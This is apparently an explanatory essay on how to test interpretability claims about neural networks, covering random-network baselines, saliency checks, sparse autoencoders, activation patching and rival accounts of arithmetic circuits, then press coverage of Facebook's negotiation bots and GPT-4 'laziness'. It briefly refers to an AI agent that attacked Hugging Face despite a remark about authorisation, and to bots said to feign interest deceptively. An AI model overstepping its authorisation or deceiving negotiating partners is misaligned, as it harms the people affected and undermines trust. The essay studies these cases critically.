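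### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers set BERT's weights (its adjustable numbers) to random values, so it had learned nothing. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and looked for sentiment in its activations.

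At each layer, they averaged the activations over the sentence and extracted the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most. They tested each component for a correlation with the positive or negative label, and some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment with some success.

The researchers left out the correction on purpose, to show what an uncorrected analysis returns. Suppose, for illustration, that someone tests 20 components at each of 13 layers, or 260 in all. If none of them has anything to do with sentiment, each test still has a 5% chance of a false hit:

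260 × 0.05 = 13

If the tests are independent, the chance of getting no false hits is 0.95^260, or about two in a million. A chart highlighting the 13 hits would appear to show where the network stores sentiment.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 260 tests, each result needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 260, or about 0.0002, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. With 300 sentences, a correlation must then be at least about 0.21 to be significant, up from 0.11 without the correction.

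The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false hits among the reported results by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 260, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Thirteen chance hits would have p-values spread fairly evenly between 0 and 0.05, so the smallest would be around 0.004, about twenty times too large. This correction would usually remove them all too.

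### Results that survive the correction

These corrections only guard against chance results, and the probe's success may have had another cause. Negative reviews use words like "awful" more often than positive ones. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. Collecting more reviews would strengthen this result. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but it was already in the words, not computed by the network.

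For someone who believes that training taught BERT about sentiment, this is a rival explanation, and it is cheap to test because it predicts that the probe will also succeed on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a formal test against a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, then calculate:

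p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies matched the trained network, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08, which is not significant at the 5% level. Twenty copies are enough to make a significant result possible, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, just under 0.05.

The researchers tried this with three kinds of probe and 100 random copies each time. The place-name test used Pythia-160m, a small language model.

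| What the probe predicted | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Better at every layer, by a wide margin | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better, by a much smaller margin |
| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia-160m) | Better, by a very wide margin | Significantly better by the final layers |

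The first row shows that beating chance was poor evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment in training. A probe was likely to beat chance either way, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a different probe or more reviews might have made that advantage significant.

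For the place names, the researchers kept Pythia's trained word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word on entry) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. This share fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. Because training produced the embeddings too, this comparison measures only what the later layers add, not everything Pythia learned about geography. A different null model would have measured something else, so researchers need to report which one they used.

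### Saliency maps that look right

Image researchers had encountered the problem years earlier with saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several methods for producing saliency maps in two ways. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. In the other they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the shuffled labels but does no better than guessing on new images, so if a map explains what a network learned about the images, it should look different for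 this network than for one trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

Two other methods, including integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Their maps still looked sensible after the researchers had randomised many layers, because the outline of a bird was still visible. But these maps also mark whether each pixel counted for or against the decision, and when the researchers compared those signs, the resemblance to the original map disappeared almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

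A saliency map that highlights the bird in a picture of a bird satisfies readers because it matches their own idea of what matters in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye alone. They note that a method could not have explained how CT scans relate to the correct diagnoses if its explanations stayed the same after diagnoses were assigned to the scans at random.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

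The sparse autoencoder is a newer method meant to break a language model's activations into meaningful parts. It is a second network trained to rebuild each set of activations by adding together a few items from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, stands for one concept. The dictionary can hold tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have another language model describe each one from examples. They then score each description by how well a model can use it to pick out the text that activates the latent.

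Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia transformer language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, automatically generated descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one.

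A control fed the network fresh random noise for every occurrence of a word, so the same word never produced the same numbers twice. Its scores were close to chance. This suggests that a network needs little more than a consistent representation of each word to get a good score.

Heap and colleagues then measured whether each latent responded to one word or to many. In the random networks, latents at every layer mostly responded to one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as would be expected if they represented more abstract concepts. The usual score did not reflect this effect of training. Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models.

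Other results support this. Earlier researchers had found that the scores separated trained from random one-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smaller models. In networks that process chess games, sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of precise edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because in the version that matched full training on interpretability, each direction could still move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which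 leaves room for a good deal of learning.

Their other experiment gives stronger evidence because they knew which features the data contained. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could find them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them. Features in real networks may be easier or harder to recover.

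### Misleading explanations of trained networks

Interpretability methods can also produce convincing but wrong explanations of trained networks. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in a trained BERT. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those about characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

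A researcher who used only the Quora questions would have had a clear and consistent explanation of neuron 221. More Quora questions would probably have supported that explanation, but a second dataset undermined it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the neurons they examined.

They also ran the same analysis on random directions, meaning arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in almost any direction will have something in common. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for a concept.

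Looking only at the strongest examples can also hide that an explanation is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets. Both "animal" and "pet" fit the pictures that activate it most, so raters who see only those pictures can't tell that "animal" is too broad. They would also need to see that the neuron doesn't respond to bears or flamingos. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring such explanations, and only five reliably penalised descriptions that were too broad or too narrow.

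Intervening on a network should give better evidence than watching it. Activation patching intervenes by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Some researchers patch only a subspace of the activations, such as a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't normally use that direction.

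Their toy network shows how. It copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

In normal use, only H3 affects the output, because H2 is always 0 and the output doesn't depend on H1. Suppose we run the network on 1, so that the units have values (1, 0, 1), and patch in activations from a run on 5 along a direction that mixes H1 and H2 equally. H1 differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits this difference between H1 and H2, adding 2 to each. The values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

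The patch takes information from H1, which normally has no effect, and uses it to switch on H2, which is normally silent. The output is still exactly what it would be if the patched direction carried the input. Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, when it works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They also found a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that fitted earlier research on how the model does this task, and further experiments confirmed its role.

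Some of the researchers who developed subspace patching responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues' test for an illusion wrongly flags good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the next step and checks whether the patch still works. When Wu and colleagues apply it to H3, the unit that actually carries the signal, only 20% of the effect remains.

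The misleading mixture of H1 and H2 does better on the same calculation, keeping 40% of the effect. Wu and colleagues note that the original code also rescales the remaining part of the direction. With rescaling, both directions keep the full effect, so in this toy network neither version of the test distinguishes the good direction from the bad one.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The suspect patches changed the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these questions right without patching. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far a patch shifts the model's preference between the two names, and that preference can shift a lot without changing the answer.

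The reply weakens the test and the claim that the problem is common, but the toy example is still valid. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses it.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such problems into four kinds:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on luck, or on the choice of data or settings | The 13 false hits in 260 tests |
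| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly | Separate scores for two features that matter only in combination |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well | Two pathways, either of which could produce the behaviour alone |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The study measures one thing and reports another | A probe finds sentiment, and the researcher says the network computes it |

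Statistical corrections deal with much of the first problem, and null models with much of the fourth. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four, and comparison with a random network does not remove it. Suppose a trained network copies its input along two pathways, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is on. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, as does one that mentions only B, so both would easily outperform a random-network baseline.

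The explanations are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them, but an intervention can test them. If a researcher forces A on while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B on in the same way rules out the explanation that mentions only A. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would separate the candidate explanations, and later work on a fully analysed small network shows how many candidates can remain.

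### What the failures imply for trained networks

Gradients passed the tests that Guided Backpropagation failed, so these results do not discredit all post-hoc explanation, which means explaining a model after training it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that such explanations only approximate a system's outputs and come from a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". This objection may be fair to some methods, but it is wrong about gradients, which researchers calculate from the network itself.

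*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) points out that people accept after-the-fact explanations from human experts. Studies have found that experts often attend to different things from the ones they give as reasons, yet people trust them because their judgments prove reliable. Oh argues that explanations of AI models can likewise be useful approximations if researchers state their limits and test them. For example, an explanation of a medical model might suggest a hypothesis about a disease, which doctors could check against other evidence.

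The comparison with experts supports less than Oh needs, because an expert's record is a reason to trust the expert's judgments but not to believe the expert's account of how they reached them. In the medical example, the hypothesis about the disease could turn out to be true even if the model had never relied on it. Oh's defence also covers only models that make predictions for science, not generative models. It excludes any method that does no better than random attribution, so a method has to pass something like a salmon test before the defence applies.

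*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a broader criticism of attempts to reverse-engineer a network's internal mechanisms. It argues that networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases where danger often lies. The essay lists methods with disappointing results, including saliency maps, the study of single neurons in BERT, and sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

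This record is a good reason to doubt promising new methods until they have been tested, but it doesn't show that trained networks lack mechanisms people could understand. In several of these studies, better measurements did distinguish trained networks from random ones, as with the more abstract latents in later layers and the place names. A short, incomplete explanation can also be useful, as with the wolf classifier's reliance on snow.

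The AI Frontiers essay instead recommends representation engineering, which its author has worked on. This approach looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. It may be more useful, but it needs the same checks. Bolukbasi and colleagues found apparent meaning in most random directions, so a researcher who finds a direction for "honesty" should compare it with random ones. If changing that direction makes the model more honest, the researcher can control the behaviour but still has to show that the model uses the direction when nobody interferes.

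## Rival accounts of how a small network does arithmetic

When two explanations both pass a comparison with random networks, researchers can't use that comparison to choose between them. Small networks that do arithmetic are good for studying this problem because researchers can inspect every weight and test every possible input, and they already know the mathematics of the task. Specialists still disagree about what some of these networks compute.

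### Memorising first, generalising later

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 when the modulus is 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The networks soon answered those pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest, as if they had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the same training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

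The network learned the rule gradually, even though its accuracy on unseen pairs rose suddenly. Nanda and colleagues showed this by working out which parts of the finished network carried the rule, then measuring those parts at earlier points in training. The parts had been improving steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay (a routine pressure in training toward smaller weights) removed the memorised answers. These results count against the rival account, in which the network memorised answers until it suddenly discovered the rule.

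### Adding numbers as angles

The rule Nanda and colleagues found places each number on a circle and adds angles. On a circle of 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 sits at 240° and 7 at 210°. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

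For 8 + 7, this gives:

cos: (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sin: (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is the position of 3. The network then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of its angular distance from that position. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on the others, so only the correct answer scores highly on all five. Each circle corresponds to a frequency, the number of times that counting from 0 to 112 goes round the circle.

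The evidence was unusually thorough. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. These tests would have exposed an explanation that named the wrong frequencies, but they were less likely to reveal that the network used the five frequencies differently from how the explanation described.

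### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described such a way in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the angle-adding method the Clock and compared two kinds of transformer trained to add modulo 59, an ordinary one like Nanda's and one with attention held constant. Attention controls how strongly a transformer draws on each of its inputs. Because that strength depends on the inputs, the network can use attention to multiply, which the trigonometric identities require. The network with constant attention could not multiply this way, but it still learned the task perfectly.

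Zhong and colleagues found that the network used the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-hour circle, 8 and 7 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction 225°. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, 45°. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network only has to work out which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint. It does this with absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute, instead of multiplication.

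The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 8 and 2 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 7 and 1. The midpoint can't show that one answer is 10 and the other 8. Pairs that are nearly opposite have midpoints near the centre and get weak scores. If w is the angle of one step and c is a candidate answer, the two methods give:

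Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score depends on the distance between the inputs, so it can be used to tell the methods apart. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs of inputs the same distance apart, and averaged this over all distances. They divided the average by the variation across all pairs and called the result distance irrelevance. It is near 0 if distance determines the score, as in the Pizza, and higher if distance makes little difference. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

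A second measurement, which compares how the score responds to small changes in the first and second inputs, was consistent with the first. The Clock predicts that these responses differ. They were 99% similar in the network with constant attention and 33% similar in the ordinary one.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the network's scores, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. Someone who didn't know about the Pizza formula might have accepted the Clock formula as a reasonable fit and attributed the rest of the variation to noise.

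Nanda and colleagues had not settled on their explanation prematurely. Nobody had yet described the Pizza, and the ordinary transformer in Zhong's study did look like a Clock. But it would have been a mistake to assume that every network that learned the task used the same method. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention. Only about a third of their one-layer networks met their strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles. Others placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

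### Are they really different?

Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers later argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this, but the networks do something similar. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of nearby points, and several circles together leave one candidate.

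For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the example Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's team had published. They examined all the neurons with the same frequency together, rather than one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the flat disc that the Pizza predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed similar patterns. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

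That conclusion may be too strong. Researchers who repeated Zhong and colleagues' two measurements found that neither always separated ordinary transformers from those with constant attention, although the second still differed strongly between the two groups by the researchers' own statistical test. They also found that some neurons in the ordinary transformers, but none in those with constant attention, carried an extra term of the sort the Clock predicts. The two kinds of network seem to be more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, though not identical.

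Other researchers still treat the matter as settled. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses the Clock as the known mechanism of a "well-understood" network, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes addition as fully reverse-engineered.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* also corrects an earlier impression that networks use a messier method to multiply modulo a prime than to add. The multiplying networks seemed to use every frequency at once because they were analysed with a tool suited to addition. Multiplication can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain.

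### The dispute over group operations

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two rearrangements of five cards in a row and name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call the 120 possible rearrangements a group because any two combine into another of the 120 and each can be undone. The numbers in modular addition also form a group.

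Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its inputs, multiplies them and picks the answer that best matches the product. Adding angles is a special case, because a rotation can also be written as a matrix. In the network they analysed, two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores. They also reported finding the matrices in the weights and the products in the neurons, and removing the parts they treated as noise did not make the network perform worse.

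Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and came to a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron helps settle one simple fact, such as whether card 1 ends up in fifth place. The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it puts card 1. The second contributes the negative of the number for the place whose card it moves to fifth. If the first puts card 1 in second place and the second moves the card in second place to fifth, the contributions might be 2 and −2, which cancel. The two contributions cancel only when card 1 finishes fifth. The rearrangements that share such a fact form a set called a coset, and enough of these facts identify the answer.

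Stander and colleagues pointed out that much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their own account equally well. Counting the cosets that two rearrangements share produces scores that also correlate with the matrix formula. Apart from one trivial case, they found neither the tables of matrices nor the multiplication.

Stander and colleagues then tested their own account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only cancellation matters. The neurons normally turn any negative total into zero. When the researchers made the neurons drop the minus sign instead, accuracy stayed perfect and the remaining error shrank, which the matrix account did not predict.

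In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; a different team from the Wu and colleagues in the patching dispute) found that both sides had noticed something true about individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Both had missed a set of vectors, or points in space, that the matrices only rearrange among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron rearranges its corners.

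This also explained why networks in the first study learned one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the first kind and ten for the second, so the network needs at least 25 neurons for one and 100 for the other.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results were only weak evidence for it, because networks that worked differently could produce similar ones.

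### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, known as a compact proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had developed it on small networks that pick the largest of several numbers. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. For the card networks, the proof has four steps:

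1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which its correct answer outscores every wrong one.
3. Calculate how far the real network could reduce that margin in the worst case.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network. If the lead in the real network can differ from this by at most 3, the correct answer must still win, but if it could differ by 6, there is no guarantee. The real network's accuracy is therefore at least the share of pairs with a guarantee.

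A good explanation should make it possible to prove a strong lower bound on the network's accuracy with less work than trying all 14,400 pairs. A short proof is not enough, since any network can be shown to be at least 0% accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as scoring accuracy and simplicity together. For instance, if an explanation shows that the idealised network treats all pairs alike, one calculation of the margin covers every pair.

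Wu and colleagues tried the test on 100 networks. Checking every pair took 2.2 seconds on average and proved 100% accuracy. Using their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Using the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network.

In many of the networks without a guarantee, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from their explanation. Yet every network they examined, including those whose workings remained unexplained, had the neuron patterns that the two earlier papers reported. Without the proofs, Wu and colleagues might have believed that they understood all 100.

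However, a bound of 0% does not refute the coset account. Researchers have to decide how to turn a verbal explanation into a calculation, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. The method is also hard to extend because small unexplained errors accumulate through the calculation, which the 2024 paper identifies as a main obstacle. A strong bound shows that an explanation describes the network closely enough to guarantee its answers, but it doesn't rule out other explanations that could do the same.

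### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations could pass the usual tests. They chose a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build this from simpler logical steps, including:

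(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both accounts give the right output for all four combinations of inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. Explaining the network requires identifying which steps it performs and which neurons perform them.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the whole task with everything else removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then listed every way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations, and found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

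They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the network exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 different placements, so interventions that would normally count as strong evidence did not distinguish between them.

The larger figure counts the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation, so it does not mean that there are 45,000 ways to compute "exclusive or". Méloux and colleagues list 56 formulas for networks of this depth. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. A circuit that can do the task alone may not be the one the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring a justification for everything an explanation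 leaves out.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

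Méloux and colleagues connect the expectation of one correct explanation to the psychological need for closure, but they also ask whether uniqueness matters. Any explanation that helps predict or control a network may satisfy someone who wants only that, but someone who claims to know how the network does arithmetic is making a stronger claim and has to address the alternatives.

### What carries over to large models

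In these tests, larger networks had more equally good explanations, and networks trained on extra tasks had fewer. A large language model is far bigger and learns far more tasks, and nobody can search one exhaustively to see which effect is stronger. The experiments therefore don't show that a language model has thousands of equally good explanations for everything it does. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large models, but argue that anyone who believes this should show why.

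Researchers also cannot assume that a mechanism from a small network reappears in a large one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a study of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, that found circles there too. The model reuses one set of circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, for all sums involving months or weekdays. The general idea carried over from the small networks, but the obvious guess about the details, a circle of 12 for months and one of 7 for weekdays, would have been wrong.

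The small networks show that an explanation can match a model's outputs and pass several interventions while a rival does equally well. Researchers who explain a large model should therefore say which rivals they considered and which result would have counted against their account. They should also separate the coarse part of the explanation from the detailed part. In the addition networks with circular arrangements, the claim that the networks rely on a few frequencies survived every later dispute, but researchers kept revising the account of how the networks use those frequencies. The finding that grokking is gradual also survived, since it depends only on which frequencies the networks use.

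The same distinction applies to the agent that attacked Hugging Face. It would be easier to show that its remark about authorisation affected what it did next than to show that the agent represented a conflict internally and resolved it in favour of its goal. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* suggests testing the stronger claim by looking for an internal signal for authorisation and checking whether its strength predicts that an agent will stop. Researchers would also have to check that the signal persists across changes of wording, task and model, and that altering it changes the agent's behaviour. The essay stresses that the arithmetic experiments do not show how those tests would turn out.

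## Public explanations of Facebook's negotiating bots and a "lazy" GPT-4

Newspaper readers and chatbot users rarely rerun experiments the way specialists can when they disagree about a small network, so an explanation of surprising AI behaviour can spread among them well before anyone tests it. In 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots for inventing their own language. In December 2023, users were complaining that GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI offered through ChatGPT, was "lazy", and a popular explanation was that the model had learned from people to slow down before Christmas.

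### Bots rewarded for good deals

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained Facebook's bots to bargain in English over a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each side, but the sides valued them differently and neither could see the other's values. If they reported different deals at the end, both scored zero.

The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. They wrote fluently but gave in too easily. The researchers then had a bot practise against another bot and rewarded it for the points it won, regardless of how it worded its messages.

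When the researchers updated both bots during practice, the bots' language diverged from human English. One published line, from a bot called Bob, began "i can i i". Each bot's messages only had to get good deals from a partner that was also changing, so nothing kept either bot close to English. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, as saying, "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

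To prevent this, Lewis and colleagues trained one bot to imitate people and then left it unchanged. After every four rounds of reward training, they gave the other bot a round of training on human conversations. The resulting bots bargained with people online, and few of them seemed to realise they were talking to a machine.

### The shutdown story

Fortune (2017) covered the research calmly on 14 June, presenting it as a step toward software that could negotiate everyday matters such as meeting times. Alarmed coverage followed at the end of July. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reports that the *Sun* asked whether machines were taking over and Australia's Seven News announced an "artificial intelligence emergency". International Business Times' *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* reported that the bots had found a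 quicker way to communicate. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* set out to debunk another version, in which the bots had done this to escape human supervision.

In a post that Netimperative quotes at length, Batra replied that AI agents often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward, and that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as "shutting down AI". In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson said the researchers stopped the bots from creating a language because it wasn't what they had set out to study.

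The easiest way to test the story that researchers had shut the bots down in fright was to read the paper. It had been public since June, and it mentions the fixed partner as an ordinary design choice. The researchers had also released their code and kept training negotiators, which would be odd if the bots had frightened them.

The setup described in the paper also makes it very unlikely that the bots were trying to escape supervision. Each bot received six numbers, giving the count and value of each type of item, plus the conversation so far. It had no information about whether anyone was reading, and no reward for being hard to understand.

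The idea of a quicker language is harder to dismiss. If the bots were developing an efficient code, they should have abandoned English when both could change and kept to it when one partner responded only to English. But the same would happen if their wording had merely drifted, so the researchers' fix worked without showing which account was right. A simple test would have been to shuffle the words in the garbled messages, or swap messages between conversations, and see whether the deals got worse. They should have got worse if the odd wording carried information, and stayed about the same if it was only a by-product of training. Counting the words needed for each deal would then have shown whether the code was any quicker than English.

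Researchers can also attribute human motives to AI. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their bots had "learnt to deceive", because some feigned interest in a worthless item and later conceded it as if making a sacrifice. They noted that deceit requires forming a hypothesis about what someone else believes. But their best bots simulated how the conversation might continue after each possible message and chose the one with the highest expected score. Asking for a worthless item could score well without the bot representing anyone's beliefs, or the bots could have learned the tactic from the human conversations. An easy way to check the second possibility would have been to count how often the bots trained only to imitate people did the same thing.

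### Complaints about GPT-4

Soon after OpenAI introduced a new version of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, at its developer event on 6 November 2023, users began complaining that GPT-4 wrote shorter and less complete code. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) posted that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", and that model behaviour can be unpredictable.

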